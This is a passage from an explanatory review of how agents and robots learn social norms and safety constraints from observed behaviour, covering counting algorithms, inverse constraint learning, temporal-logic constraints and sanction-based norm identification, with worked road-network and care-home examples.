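As printed, the pseudocode never increases *on*, the count against an obligation. Because *on* stays at zero, the algorithm accepts an obligation to do anything that somebody has done at least once, and the threshold *OT* has no effect.

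This defeats the purpose of counting, because a single violation still eliminates a prohibition. If one driver drives past the school, the school becomes a potential obligation. If the prohibition on the school also passes its test, the sanity check removes both norms. If it fails, only the false obligation is left. Under the printed rules, as in the basic algorithm, the final list of prohibitions can contain only things that nobody has ever done.

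The last line that updates the counters contains another mistake. It reads the count for avoiding a state in a given task but stores the increased count under a different entry, so the count for the avoided state never rises. If the five places in the network are states, and drivers have visited each at least once, the printed algorithm returns an obligation to visit all five and no prohibitions. The basic algorithm starts with these same norms before it processes any runs.

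The paper's text describes *on* as a count of the times an obligation appears not to be valid, so wherever the basic algorithm would delete an obligation, the corrected version should add one to *on* instead. If the places are treated as subtasks, the four-route example needs no other change.

In other networks, *fy* must go up at most once per run. The pseudocode increases it inside a loop over the alternative plans, so a single journey can add several counts for one avoided place. Suppose twenty routes pass the toll, one lane bypasses it, and 3 out of 100 drivers take the lane. Each of the three adds 20 to the count for a prohibition on the toll, one for every route they could have taken through it. The ratio is then 60/97, or 0.62, which is above a threshold of 0.5, so the algorithm accepts the prohibition. The sanity check then removes both the prohibition and the true obligation. Counting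 once per run gives 3/97, or 0.03, and the obligation remains.

The pseudocode also accepts a prohibition when there is no evidence either way. Oren and Meneguzzi do this on purpose, pointing out that a prohibition needs no positive examples if there are no negative ones. This reverses how the basic algorithm treats tasks the learner has never observed. For such a task, the counting version accepts every possible prohibition and no obligations. A newcomer who had watched only journeys to work would consider everything forbidden on a journey to the hospital. Requiring *fy* to be at least one would avoid this and match the existing rule for obligations.

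The counters also take up too much memory for any domain of reasonable size, according to Cranefield and colleagues, because the method needs a pair of numbers for every possible norm. After the correction, some of these numbers are redundant, because *fn* always equals *oy*, and *on* is the number of runs containing the task minus *oy*. Storing one total of runs for each task would replace both *fn* and *on*. The planner would still have to generate every alternative plan for every run.

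### A hundred runs with the corrected counts

Suppose the newcomer watches 100 journeys from A to D. Drivers take R1 on 48 of them, R2 on 47, R3 on 3 and R4 on 2. The five journeys on R3 and R4 each contain a violation, and the basic algorithm would infer no norms, as in the fourth row of the earlier table.

The corrected version counts each place once per journey. Each place a driver misses lies on some other route, so *fy* equals *on* throughout. Both thresholds are 0.5, the value Cranefield and colleagues used when they tested the counting version.

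| Place | Journeys that visit it | Journeys that miss it | Ratio for an obligation | Ratio for a prohibition | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toll | 98 | 2 | 49 | 0.02 | obligatory |
| Bridge | 48 | 52 | 0.92 | 1.08 | both norms pass, so both go |
| Market | 47 | 53 | 0.89 | 1.13 | both norms pass, so both go |
| School | 3 | 97 | 0.03 | 32.3 | prohibited |
| Lane | 2 | 98 | 0.02 | 49 | prohibited |

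The learner again infers both true norms, and it no longer infers any norm about the bridge or the market. The false prohibition on the lane remains. Its ratio is 49, compared with 32.3 for the true prohibition on the school, so no single threshold for prohibitions can keep the true one and remove the false one. The lane prohibition has the same ratio as the toll obligation because every driver either passes the toll or takes the lane, so any journey that counts for or against one norm counts the same way for the other.

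The basic algorithm removed the false lane prohibition after the R4 runs, but the counting version treats those runs as rare exceptions, just as it treats the R3 runs as rare exceptions to the school prohibition. Because it tolerates violations of true norms, it also takes longer to remove false ones.

The counting version makes better use of additional data. If drivers break a norm 5% of the time, the basic algorithm has a 0.6% chance of keeping it after 100 runs. The corrected counting version removes the same obligation only if there are at least 34 violations in those 100 runs, and the chance of that is effectively zero. More runs bring the observed frequency closer to the true one, so the longer the newcomer watches, the less likely the counting version is to discard a norm that drivers usually keep.

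With very few journeys, the two versions make the same mistakes. After a single journey along R3, every frequency is 0 or 1, and the counting version also lists the school as obligatory and the bridge, market and lane as forbidden. If the next driver takes R1, half the journeys have passed the school, and the sanity check removes both norms about it. If a third driver takes R2, the prohibition on the school comes back. One driver who makes many journeys can have a more lasting effect. If a habitual offender makes 40 of the 100 journeys, always along R3, the sanity check removes the prohibition on the school even if nobody else goes there. Counting drivers instead of journeys would prevent this.

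### What the thresholds require

Let f be the share of runs of a task in which something occurs, and suppose that it was always available as an alternative when it didn't occur. The two tests then become

$$\frac{f}{1-f}>OT \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{1-f}{f}>FT.$$

With both thresholds at 0.5, an obligation passes when the frequency f is greater than one third, and a prohibition passes when f is less than two thirds. Between these values both pass, and the sanity check removes them, so an obligation survives only if f is at least two thirds, and a prohibition only if f is at most one third. An obligation therefore needs at least twice as much evidence for it as against it, although the threshold alone would accept one with almost twice as much evidence against it as for it.

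Lowering both thresholds below 1 therefore makes norms harder to accept, which a designer may not expect. At 0.1, for example, an obligation needs a frequency of at least 1/1.1, or 91%. The least demanding setting is 1, which accepts an obligation if more than half of the runs fulfil it and a prohibition if fewer than half break it. In the 100-run example, that setting would forbid both the bridge and the market, because drivers used each on slightly fewer than half of the journeys. The newcomer would then have to pass the toll without using any of the three roads beyond it.

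A threshold of 0.5 causes the same problem as soon as there are three popular legal routes. Suppose the town builds a route past the toll and along the harbour, and 99 compliant drivers divide equally among the bridge, the market and the harbour. Each place has a frequency of one third, so the counting version forbids all three. It leaves the newcomer with no acceptable journey, although nobody has broken a norm. The basic algorithm would permit all three places after one driver had used each.

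This mistake comes from treating every omission as possible avoidance. A driver who crosses the bridge has to miss the market and the harbour, whether or not they are forbidden, and the more options there are, the more the driver omits. This may partly explain why Cranefield and colleagues found that the counting version inferred too many norms and left the agent over-constrained.

A higher threshold for prohibitions reduces the problem. With *FT* at 19, the algorithm infers that a place is forbidden only if fewer than 5% of journeys visit it. In the 100-run example, the school and the lane would still be forbidden, and the harbour would be allowed. But in a town with 25 equally popular routes, the algorithm would again infer a norm against each route, because each would carry only 4% of the traffic. A fixed threshold doesn't account for how often drivers would use a route if there were no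 norm. If drivers chose freely among four equally attractive routes, about 25 journeys in 100 would pass the school, so 3 is surprisingly few. With 25 such routes, about 4 journeys in 100 would use each one even without a norm.

### Obligations and conventions with the same counts

Even with well-chosen thresholds, counts cannot distinguish an obligation from a convention that agents follow equally often. Suppose carers are obliged to check the diet sheet, and do so on 95 of 100 snack rounds. Out of habit, they also serve the window tables first on 95 of the 100 rounds. Each behaviour has 95 counts for an obligation and 5 against, a ratio of 19, so any rule that uses only these numbers must accept both obligations or reject both. Observing another thousand rounds would give more precise estimates of the two frequencies, but would not show which behaviour is obligatory.

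A threshold can separate norms from conventions only if agents follow norms more strictly than conventions. Often they don't, since many drivers exceed the speed limit, while almost everybody brushes their teeth in the morning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) uses tooth-cleaning to show that a norm isn't the same as a common pattern of behaviour. People clean their teeth whether or not they expect others to do it. In contrast, someone who expected their co-workers to insist on pay by seniority would not even ask for pay in proportion to their education.

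A norm can also exist when the behaviour it requires never appears. The same article describes Colin Turnbull's study of the Ik, a starving group of hunter-gatherers who had norms of reciprocity. They hunted alone and in secret to avoid meeting anyone they had to share their prey with. Because an observer of their hunts would see no sharing, the counting version would conclude that hunters were forbidden to share, since it accepts a prohibition on any action that has never been observed. The secrecy is evidence of the real norm, but the counters do not record it.

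Several other methods rely on frequency. In a review of norm-learning methods, Alcaraz identifies a group that accepts a behaviour as a potential norm once it has occurred more than a set number of times. The review also separates descriptive norms, which emerge from what agents do, from injunctive norms, which somebody explicitly reinforces. Counts measure only descriptive norms. Cranefield and colleagues describe an earlier project, EMIL, in which an observer treats behaviour A as a norm if it is more common than behaviour B in the same context. EMIL's observers also hear commands and evaluations, which carry information about what people approve of, but the observers must already know how to interpret them.

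*A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026) defines a behaviour as normative when a conventional pattern of sanctioning encourages it or discourages the alternative. Under this definition, counting how often a behaviour occurs is not enough to show that it is a norm. The reactions on the five exceptional rounds distinguish the carers' two regularities, because a colleague objects when a carer skips the diet sheet but nobody minds when a carer begins at the wrong table. Li and colleagues give learners this kind of evidence in NormGym, where a red cross marks each violation.

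The counters also don't account for the effort each choice takes, and neither does the basic algorithm. If carers still check the diet sheet when the nurses' desk is at the far end of the building, but serve the window tables first only when those tables are nearest, habit or convenience explains the second pattern better than the first. This is only suggestive, because people will go to some trouble for a habit and may neglect an inconvenient duty.

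### Duties that arise from a violation

Some norms apply only once another norm has been broken. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* defines a *contrary-to-duty obligation* as an obligation about what ought to be the case if something wrong is true. Somebody who hurts a friend should apologise, and somebody who returns library books late must pay a fine. Oren and Meneguzzi note that their algorithms do not cover such duties, because their norm language cannot express them. In that language, a norm can apply to travelling from A to D, but not to "travelling from A to D after missing the toll".

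Suppose a driver who misses the toll must go to the toll office and pay there. Under the no-violation assumption, nobody misses the toll, so the newcomer never expects to see this duty carried out. The counting version allows for violations but draws the wrong conclusion from them. Suppose that in the 100-run example only the two R4 drivers visit the office. The office then has 2 visits and 98 omissions, so the algorithm infers that visiting it is prohibited. A newcomer who had missed the toll would then think that going to pay was a further violation. The algorithm doesn't keep a separate count for drivers who missed the toll, among whom there are 2 visits and no omissions.

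Adding these duties to a norm language requires some care, because a straightforward translation into logic can produce a contradiction. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains the difficulty with a broken promise and an apology, and the toll has the same structure:

- Drivers ought to pass the toll.
- It ought to be that if they pass the toll, they do not call at the office.
- If they do not pass the toll, they ought to call at the office.
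- This driver does not pass the toll.

All four statements can be true together. But in Standard Deontic Logic, the usual textbook system, the first two imply that this driver ought not to call at the office and the last two imply that the driver ought to, and the system does not allow both. The philosopher Roderick Chisholm discussed a puzzle of this kind in 1963, and others have since proposed many solutions. One is to specify when each obligation applies. The driver's duty to pass the toll holds while that is still possible, and the duty to call at the office begins once the toll is behind them.

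A norm learner could follow this approach by making the context depend on what has already happened in the run. Oren and Meneguzzi list contexts richer than tasks as future work. Cranefield and colleagues' later language has norms that take effect when an agent reaches a particular place, so it can express the rule that drivers who enter the lane must eventually call at the office. That rule is tied to the lane rather than to the missed toll, so if the town opened a second road around the toll, a learner using this language would have to discover the duty again for drivers on that road.

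## Robots that learn from demonstrations assumed to be safe

Robotics researchers have developed methods that consider how attractive an avoided option was, which neither version of Oren and Meneguzzi's algorithm does. In *inverse constraint learning*, the learner is given the reward an expert is pursuing, such as a short journey, and the expert's demonstrations, which it assumes are safe. It looks for behaviour that would have earned more reward but that the expert never chose, and infers that this behaviour is forbidden.

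In this field, the observed runs are called demonstrations, and a *constraint* is anything the expert must avoid. Constraints can be physical limits as well as norms. Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a car that stays below 100 km/h because of a speed limit and below a certain acceleration because of its engine. Their learner treats both as constraints and does not work out which of them the driver could break.

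### Weighing what the expert passed up

Scobee and Sastry assume that experts usually, but not always, choose runs with high rewards. If C is the set of forbidden things and R(ξ) is the total reward of a run ξ, then

$$P(\xi\mid C)=\frac{e^{R(\xi)}}{Z(C)}\ \text{ if } \xi \text{ avoids } C,\ \text{ and } 0 \text{ otherwise,}$$

where Z(C) is the sum of e<sup>R</sup> over all runs that avoid C. The learner looks for the set C that makes the demonstrations most probable. A single demonstration that enters C reduces this probability to zero, so the no-violation assumption is built into the formula. Among the remaining sets, the best one rules out the runs that the expert would most probably have made if nothing were forbidden.

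In the four-route network, R1 and R2 comply with both norms, R3 passes the prohibited school, and R4 takes the lane and misses the obligatory toll. Suppose e<sup>R</sup> is 1 for R1 and R2, 2 for R3 because it is quicker, and 0.1 for R4 because the lane is very slow. Without norms, drivers would take R3 on 49% of journeys and R4 on 2%. If every observed driver takes R1 or R2, a ban on the school makes each journey 1.95 times as probable, and adding a ban on the lane raises that probability by a further factor of only 1.05. Over ten journeys, these factors compound to about 800 and 1.6.

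The learner adds constraints one at a time, starting with the one that improves the fit most, and stops when the next would improve it by less than a threshold. Scobee and Sastry measure the fit by KL divergence, which is how far the predicted runs differ from the observed ones, and set the threshold at 0.1. Banning the school improves the fit by 0.67 and banning the lane improves it by 0.05, so the learner bans only the school. Without a stopping rule or some other limit on the candidate constraints, the best solution would always be to forbid everything that no demonstration contains.

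The learner avoids the false prohibition on the lane, but it also fails to learn that drivers must pass the toll, because R4 is the only route that avoids the toll. The method overlooks norms against things people seldom want to do. In Scobee and Sastry's test, on a 9-by-9 grid with 100 demonstrations, it did not find a real ban on moving diagonally up and to the left, because agents travelling from the bottom-left corner to the bottom-right one would hardly ever have made that move anyway. The omission does little harm until the learner gets a task for which the forbidden move is useful.

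Scobee and Sastry also tested the method on 16 volunteers who walked around an obstacle on the floor. The learner correctly inferred an obstacle in the middle of the room, along with three spurious constraints. They had first recorded people crossing the same space without the obstacle, to find out what reward the walkers were pursuing. A norm learner could do something similar by watching the same drivers when the norm does not apply, if such observations were available.

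### A game between two programs

Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, turned the problem into a game. One program, the policy player, looks for the behaviour that earns the most reward under the current constraint. The other, the constraint player, then changes the constraint so that it penalises the policy player's behaviour as much as possible compared with the expert's. Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025), in *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube*, write the two steps as

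$$\hat c=\arg\max_{c}\ \frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathbb E_i\bigl[J(\pi_{k,i},c)-J(\pi^{E}_{k},c)\bigr],\qquad \pi_{k}=\arg\max_{\pi}J(\pi,r_k)\ \text{ subject to }\ J(\pi,\hat c)\le\delta.$$

There are K tasks, each with a known reward r<sub>k</sub>. A *policy* π is a rule for choosing actions, and J(π, f) is the expected total of f over a run when an agent follows π. The expert's policy for task k is π<sup>E</sup><sub>k</sub>, the learner's policy in round i is π<sub>k,i</sub>, and δ is the amount of cost the learner may incur.

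On the road network, the policy player starts with no constraint and takes R3, the quickest route. The constraint player puts a penalty on the school, because the learner goes there and the expert drivers never do. In the next round, the policy player switches to R1 or R2.

So far the policy player has never used the lane, so the constraint player gains nothing by forbidding it. But programmers often give the policy player a bonus for varied behaviour, which makes it try every route occasionally. As Kim and colleagues point out, the constraint player then does best by forbidding every state that the expert did not visit. This brings back the false prohibitions of the basic algorithm.

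Their remedy is to use demonstrations of many tasks that share the same constraint. A kitchen robot should not break plates whether it is making toast or washing up, and an expert who does both jobs visits more of the kitchen than one who only makes toast. They tested this on a simulated four-legged robot in a maze, where it could walk through the walls but was penalised for doing so. The learner inferred walls that did not exist when it had demonstrations of only one task, and these would have blocked more than half of the ten tasks. It recovered the maze approximately when it learned from all ten together. Learning ten constraints separately and then combining them did not work.

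Pooling demonstrations from different tasks is appropriate only if the constraint is the same for every task. A learner that pooled snack rounds with demonstrations of helping a fallen resident would drop the prohibition on passing the television, because carers pass it on their way to help. Oren and Meneguzzi's algorithm avoids this by keeping a separate set of norms for each task, so it needs enough demonstrations of each task to remove false norms.

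### States from which failure is inevitable

Qadri and colleagues prove that when the method works perfectly, the learner recovers the *backward reachable tube*, BRT(F), which is usually larger than the *failure set*, F. Suppose an expert drives through a forest and must not hit a tree. The failure set contains the states in which the car has already hit one. The backward reachable tube contains these states and all those from which a collision is inevitable, such as speeding towards a trunk two metres away.

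They first show that avoiding F and avoiding the tube allow exactly the same policies:

- A policy that never hits a tree never enters the tube, because every continuation from inside the tube ends in a collision.
- A policy that never enters the tube never hits a tree, because the tube includes all the collisions.

The best policy is therefore the same under both rules, so safe demonstrations can't reveal which rule the expert follows.

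The second part of the proof shows why the learner chooses the larger set. With no constraint and a bonus for varied behaviour, the policy player visits every state with some probability. The expert, whose behaviour is equally varied, visits every state outside the tube and none inside it. The constraint player has to tell the two apart, and the best cost function for this is

$$\hat c_1(s)=\log\frac{\rho_{\text{learner}}(s)}{\rho_{\text{expert}}(s)},$$

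where ρ is how often each of them visits state s. This cost is finite wherever the expert goes and infinite wherever the expert never goes, which is the tube. A single round of the game is enough.

The result depends on the expert visiting every safe state. Real experts miss some, and these get the same infinite cost as a collision. Qadri and colleagues note that many tasks together come closer to full coverage. They also define "inevitable" by the worst possible disturbance, such as the strongest gust of wind. If experts met only mild winds, some of their safe runs might cross the edge of the tube, which would make the learned set smaller.

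Norms can produce the same effect. If a one-way street leads only past the school, compliant drivers never turn into it, and the learner infers that the street itself is prohibited. This error resembles the false prohibition on (0,0) in Oren and Meneguzzi's grid, except that the street comes before the prohibited place instead of after it.

To test the theorem, Qadri and colleagues simulated a car that had to avoid a round obstacle. One version of the car could change its speed and direction by about twice as much as the other. For each version, they trained experts that knew where the obstacle was and collected demonstrations for about 200 combinations of start and goal. They also calculated the true tubes with a separate numerical solver. The less agile car had the larger tube, and for both cars the learned constraint resembled the tube, with errors where there were few demonstrations.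 For the agile car, the tube was almost the same as the obstacle. Earlier studies often used agile robots, which may explain why researchers thought the method recovered the failure set.

### Applying the constraint to a different robot

The tube depends on how the demonstrator moves, so a constraint learned from one robot may not suit another. On a road too narrow for swerving, a car travelling at speed v with braking deceleration b needs a distance of v²/2b to stop. At 20 metres per second, a car with b = 4 m/s² needs 50 metres and a car with b = 8 m/s² needs 25. A learner that has watched only the first car will treat being 40 metres from an obstacle at that speed as forbidden. If the second car uses this constraint, it has to stay farther from obstacles than it needs to.

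Qadri and colleagues analyse such transfers mathematically. A constraint learned from a less agile robot makes a more agile one too cautious, and may make its task impossible. A constraint learned from a robot so agile that its tube equals the failure set works well for any other robot, provided that the other robot accounts for its own dynamics when planning. The car with weak brakes would then reject a plan that ends in a collision. If it checked only whether its current state was forbidden, it would brake too late.

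They suggest collecting demonstrations from robots that move in different ways, learning a constraint from each, and forbidding only the states that all the constraints forbid. The same problem arises among people. A carer with a heavy trolley may keep two metres away from the residents' chairs because the trolley is hard to stop. A newcomer carrying a tray could infer a norm against walking near the chairs, and would need to watch somebody else with a tray to find out that there isn't one.

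Demonstrators can also be limited by their equipment. *When a Robot is More Capable than a Human* (2025) concerns skilled people who control a robot through an interface that restricts its movements, so their demonstrations reach the goal inefficiently. The proposed method learns a reward from the changes of state the experts achieve, not from their actions, so the robot can look for faster ways to reach the goal.

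### Obligations in a supermarket

These methods learn only what to avoid. *Using Simple Deontic Constraints for Fast Norm-Conforming Reinforcement Learning* (Scheutz and Little, 2025) describes a learner that also infers what an agent must do. The learner records which actions the experts took in each state of a task. If they always took the same action in a state, the learner treats it as obligatory there. If they took different actions, it treats all of them as permitted. It treats actions that no expert took as forbidden unless it has other evidence. The learner then uses trial and error to find the best way to do the task, choosing only among the actions it considers permitted.

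Scheutz and Little assume that all the experts follow the same norms and that every action has the intended result. They call the learner "maximally conservative" and acknowledge that a supposedly obligatory action may simply be the best one, and that a supposedly forbidden action may only be inefficient.

They tested it in a simulated supermarket with 437 squares, where the agent had to fetch a shopping basket from any starting point. Programs called monitors detected breaches of twelve norms, including those against shoplifting, bumping into people and leaving through the entrance. To create an expert, they trained an agent that lost points for each breach, then recorded 1,000 of its runs.

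The learner inferred an obligatory action for 278 (about 80%) of the 349 squares that the agent could enter, excluding the goal. With these constraints, an agent completed the task nearly every time from the start of training. An agent without them needed about 1,500 practice runs to do well, even though it was told about its violations.

However, the result describes the supermarket's norms poorly. None of the twelve norms requires a shopper to step north from a particular square. The learned obligations mostly reflect the route that one trained agent preferred. Because such an agent tends to repeat the same action on the same square, further runs would correct few of them. A false obligation could even cause a violation. In this test the state included only the learner's own position, so an obligation to step north would still apply if another shopper were standing on the square to the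 north.

A second algorithm looks for more general obligations by comparing runs at the places they have in common. It inferred from two complete shopping trips with different lists that a shopper must at some point hold a basket, put something in it, pay and reach the exit. Only paying corresponds to one of the twelve norms. The other three are steps in the task as the experts performed it. The simulated shop also provides carts, so a customer who used one instead of a basket would do nothing wrong but would still break the inferred obligation to hold a basket.

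If one demonstrator left without paying, the first algorithm would add each step of that run to the permitted actions and could not remove any of them later. *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (2026) describes a learner that treats unobserved behaviour less rigidly. It treats states outside the demonstrations as probably unsafe but is designed to avoid becoming overcautious.

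### Constraints over time, and exceptions

Some norms, such as "stay out of the ward until you have washed your hands", depend on the order of events. In *ILCL*, Cho, Jang and Park (2025) infer these norms as formulas in temporal logic, which has operators for "always", "eventually" and "until". A formula with "eventually" can require something to happen, so the method covers obligations as well as prohibitions.

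Cho and colleagues keep the two-player game but replace the constraint player with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and alters formulas and keeps those with the best scores. The score of a formula φ is

$$\mathcal F(\varphi)=\bigl(\text{share of the learner's runs that violate }\varphi\bigr)\times\prod_{\xi\in\text{expert runs}}\mathbb 1[\xi\text{ satisfies }\varphi].$$

The last factor is 1 if every expert run satisfies the formula and 0 otherwise, so a single violation eliminates the true formula. Cho and colleagues used 20 demonstrations for their navigation tasks and 100 for their manipulation tasks. If experts had broken the constraint on 5% of runs, even the smaller set would have had only a 36% chance of containing no violations.

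When the experts complied fully, the learned formulas were often close to the true ones. One navigation task required the agent to avoid red areas at all times and blue areas until it reached a green one. The learner recovered this rule with slightly different distances, and 1.3% of runs that obeyed the learned rule broke the true one. In a task that required visiting three areas in order, the figure was 18.5%.

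The results were worse when a robot had to learn a new policy from the formula. When inserting a peg into holes at unfamiliar angles, the robot violated the true constraint at some point in 63.3% of runs. Cho and colleagues attribute this partly to the training method, which sometimes allows a small violation in return for a higher reward, so a robot can break a norm that it has inferred correctly.

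*Symplex* (Deane and Ray, 2025) deals with norms that have exceptions. Its system learns readable rules, such as "stay on the road", from expert runs in a traffic simulator, and enforces each rule with a penalty instead of an absolute ban. Deane and Ray then gave the system new expert runs in which a pothole blocked the road. It learned a rule against driving into the pothole, with a larger penalty than the older rule. The car left the road, drove around the hole and came back, whereas an absolute ban on leaving the road would have left it stuck. The older rule still applied elsewhere.

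Deane and Ray loosen the assumption differently. They still treat the expert runs as correct, but allow a later run to qualify a rule instead of deleting it. If one driver leaves the road to avoid a pothole and another does so to overtake a queue, the runs alone don't show which driver had a valid exception. A person can guide Symplex towards the right exceptions while it forms its rules. Deane and Ray illustrate the system with a case study and give no error rates.

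### Learning without unsafe data

Many of these learners have to try forbidden actions to find out that they are forbidden. For example, the policy player in the two-player game drives past the school in its first round, which is harmless only in a simulator. Some methods use existing recordings instead of experimenting, but the recordings have to include runs that may be unsafe.

*Learning Unknown Constraints Without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026) describes a system that needs only safe demonstrations. The system uses them to learn a model of how the robot moves. It then takes a short stretch of an expert run, alters the actions at random and uses the model to predict what would have happened. If the altered version would have earned more reward, including expected later reward, the system treats it as an example of forbidden behaviour.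 The system also uses the expert's own path as evidence, because a constraint probably lies wherever a small change would have increased the reward and the expert did not make it.

Zhang and colleagues prove that this inference is valid under ideal conditions. Suppose the expert's run earns the most reward of any compliant run, but altering a stretch of it and then continuing in the best compliant way would earn more. If the altered stretch were compliant, the whole new run would be compliant and would earn more than the expert's, which is impossible, so the altered stretch must contain a violation.

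The argument holds only if the expert obeys the norms and performs the task as well as they allow. If the drivers don't know about a legal shortcut, the system simulates it, calculates that it saves time and wrongly classifies it as forbidden. If a driver breaks a norm to save time, fewer alternatives are faster than what the driver did, and the system may miss the norm. The proof also assumes that the model predicts movements correctly, which is least certain for behaviour far from the demonstrations.

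Zhang and colleagues regard these conditions as an approximation, and their method worked fairly well without meeting them exactly. In four simulated mazes, the overlap between the true and inferred forbidden areas averaged 0.71, where 1 is a perfect match. The average was 0.43 for ICSDICE, an earlier method that also received possibly unsafe runs. In five simulated robot tasks, robots trained with the new method's constraints had 35% to 97% fewer violations than robots trained with ICSDICE.

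### Demonstrators who sometimes break the constraint

Other methods allow violations in the demonstrations. *Learning Soft Constraints From Constrained Expert Demonstrations* (Gaurav, Rezaee and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes two readings of the rule "do not use more than 3 units of energy". A hard constraint applies the limit to every run, while a soft constraint applies it to the average, so some runs may use more if others use less.

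Their learner also alternates between improving its policy and adjusting the constraint, but the second step becomes

$$c^{*}=\arg\max_{c}\ \min_{\pi\in\Pi}J(\pi,c)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J(\pi^{E},c)\le\beta,$$

where Π is the set of policies found so far and β is a fixed budget. The learner makes those policies as costly as it can while keeping the expert's average cost within the budget. One expert violation no longer eliminates a constraint, because it only adds to the average. In theory, the procedure ends with a policy that behaves like the expert's. Gaurav and colleagues use a simpler version in practice, which loses this guarantee but still converged in their experiments.

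Suppose drivers pass the school on 3 of 100 journeys, only passing the school carries a cost, and the budget β is 0.3. The cost of passing it can then rise to 10, because 3% of 10 is 0.3. A policy that always passes the school far exceeds the budget, so the learner has inferred a real restriction. But the learner has the same budget as the drivers, so if it maximises its reward, it will take the quicker route past the school on 3% of its own journeys. It has learned to break the norm as often as the drivers do, when it should have learned that they ought not to pass the school at all.

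Gaurav and colleagues also describe a 2021 method by Glazier and colleagues that turns the constraint into a penalty subtracted from the reward. In Scobee and Sastry's formula, this makes a forbidden run less likely instead of impossible. In the earlier example, 95 of the 100 journeys were on R1 and R2, 3 on R3 and 2 on R4. With the rewards assumed above, the penalties that best fit these journeys are about 3.5 for passing the school and 0.9 for taking the lane.

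This improves on Oren and Meneguzzi's counting version, which found stronger evidence for a norm against using the lane than for one against passing the school. The penalty accounts for the fact that few drivers would use a slow lane anyway, while about half would pass the school if they were free to. The penalty still doesn't show that drivers are following a norm, since they might dislike driving past schools. It also doesn't separate how strict the norm is from how often drivers decide to comply, which Bayesian methods with a compliance rate try to do.

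### When choosing the demonstrators is enough

In most of these studies, someone who already knew the constraint made sure the demonstrators complied with it. Kim and colleagues and Qadri and colleagues trained their experts with the true constraint, and Scheutz and Little penalised theirs for violations. Scobee and Sastry reason that demonstrations are consistent with the constraints "by the fact that they were selected to be provided".

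It is reasonable to assume that demonstrations contain no violations if they were selected by someone who can recognise violations, even if that person can't write down the rule. A driving instructor, for example, can pick out good journeys without being able to specify what makes them good. Selection also works when violations leave an obvious trace, such as a dent in the car. A newcomer watching strangers has neither advantage, and would need to know the norms already to pick out the compliant runs.

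Even a good selector may miss some violations. Suppose 5% of runs break a norm and the selector removes nine in ten of these. About 0.5% of the remaining runs then contain a violation. The chance that a learner assuming no violations keeps the norm after 100 demonstrations rises from 0.6% to 59%. With 1,000 demonstrations, the number Scheutz and Little used, it falls to about 0.5%. If a single violation can mislead a method, it needs a stricter selector as the number of demonstrations grows.

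Selection can also hide risks. Suppose carers who hurry with hot soup spill it on a resident one time in five, and the manager discards the recordings with spills. In the remaining recordings, hurrying never causes a spill, so a robot may learn that hurrying is safe. Scobee and Sastry consider such cases in an appendix and adjust their model to fit the selected demonstrations. They note that the adjusted probabilities describe the apparent behaviour in those demonstrations, not how the world works.

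A learner with a mistaken assumption about the reward can infer false constraints even when every demonstration is compliant. Gaurav and colleagues say it is hard to tell whether an expert is obeying a constraint, maximising a reward or doing both, and for simplicity they assume that the reward is known. If the assumed reward omits drivers' dislike of the crowded market, the learner will infer a ban on going there, as the basic algorithm does, and more demonstrations will only make it more confident.

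Demonstrations can also be safe but uninformative. A journey that would never have gone near the school gives no evidence about whether drivers may pass it. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2025) describes a learner that chooses the start and goal of the next demonstration so that the expert's route will reduce the learner's uncertainty about the constraint. A newcomer could likewise ask a driver to make a trip for which the school road is the obvious shortcut.

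An instructor who can recognise violations could label them instead of discarding them. A single recording of a driver passing the school, labelled as a violation, would give the learner direct evidence that something on that journey was forbidden. The learner would not need to know how much time the school road would have saved.

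## Learning from punished violations instead of compliance

Bystanders often point out violations, as an instructor could. When a stranger shouts at somebody who has just dropped litter, anyone watching can tell that the litterer did something wrong. Savarimuthu, Cranefield and colleagues, in *Internal agent architecture for norm identification*, describe a learner that looks for a norm only when it sees a *sanction*, a visible punishing response such as a yell or a shake of the head. The method therefore learns from violations, which the no-violation assumption rules out. *Identifying prohibition norms in agent societies* (2013) presents a fuller version.

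Sanctions also help to distinguish norms from conventions, as with the carers' two regularities. Savarimuthu and colleagues hold that a convention may become a norm once people are sanctioned for departing from it. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* treats a sanction as both a punishment for its target and a signal to everyone who sees it or hears about it.

### What happened before the punishment

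The learner records what nearby agents do. When one agent sanctions another, the learner takes the last few actions of the sanctioned agent, for example "eat, litter, move". The number of actions it takes is the window size, which is three here. Once it has collected several of these records, it uses *association rule mining* to find the actions and sequences of actions that tend to come before a sanction. Shops use the same technique to find which products customers tend to buy together.

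The algorithm starts with single actions and keeps those that appear in a large enough share of the records. It joins these into pairs, keeps the pairs that reach the same threshold, and continues up to the window size. It also tries repeated actions, because a society might tolerate littering once but punish littering twice.

*Identifying prohibition norms in agent societies* works through ten records, with these results:

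| Action or sequence | Share of the ten records |
|---|---|
| Eat | 100% |
| Litter | 100% |
| Eat, then litter | 100% |
| Litter, then eat | 50% |
| Move | 40% |
| Eat, litter, eat | 30% |

Suppose the park's only norm is a prohibition on littering. A threshold of 50% leaves four candidates, and a threshold of 100% still leaves three. Eating is one of the three, because everyone who got shouted at for littering had also been eating. Observing more sanctions won't rule out eating if litterers always eat first.

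If many agents eat, take their rubbish to a bin and are never reprimanded, eating is probably allowed. But the algorithm looks only at the behaviour that came before a sanction, so it misses this evidence. Oren and Meneguzzi's algorithm does use every run, but it ignores reprimands.

The learner instead asks a neighbour about its candidates one at a time, starting with the most frequent. It could ask for a full list of norms at the start, but the list might be long and mostly irrelevant, and a stranger might lie. Asking only about acts it has seen precede sanctions limits how far a lie can mislead it. The neighbour can still lie about those acts, so the paper suggests that the learner could commit a suspected offence and see what happens.

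To learn a norm by asking, a newcomer needs a neighbour who knows it and a vocabulary they share. Oren and Meneguzzi designed their method for societies where newcomers may lack both.

### The simulated park

In the main simulation, 100 agents moved around a grid. Of these, 50 never littered, 46 littered, and 4 never littered and sometimes punished those who did. One agent had the same three candidates as in the worked example when the threshold was 100%, and seven when it was 25%.

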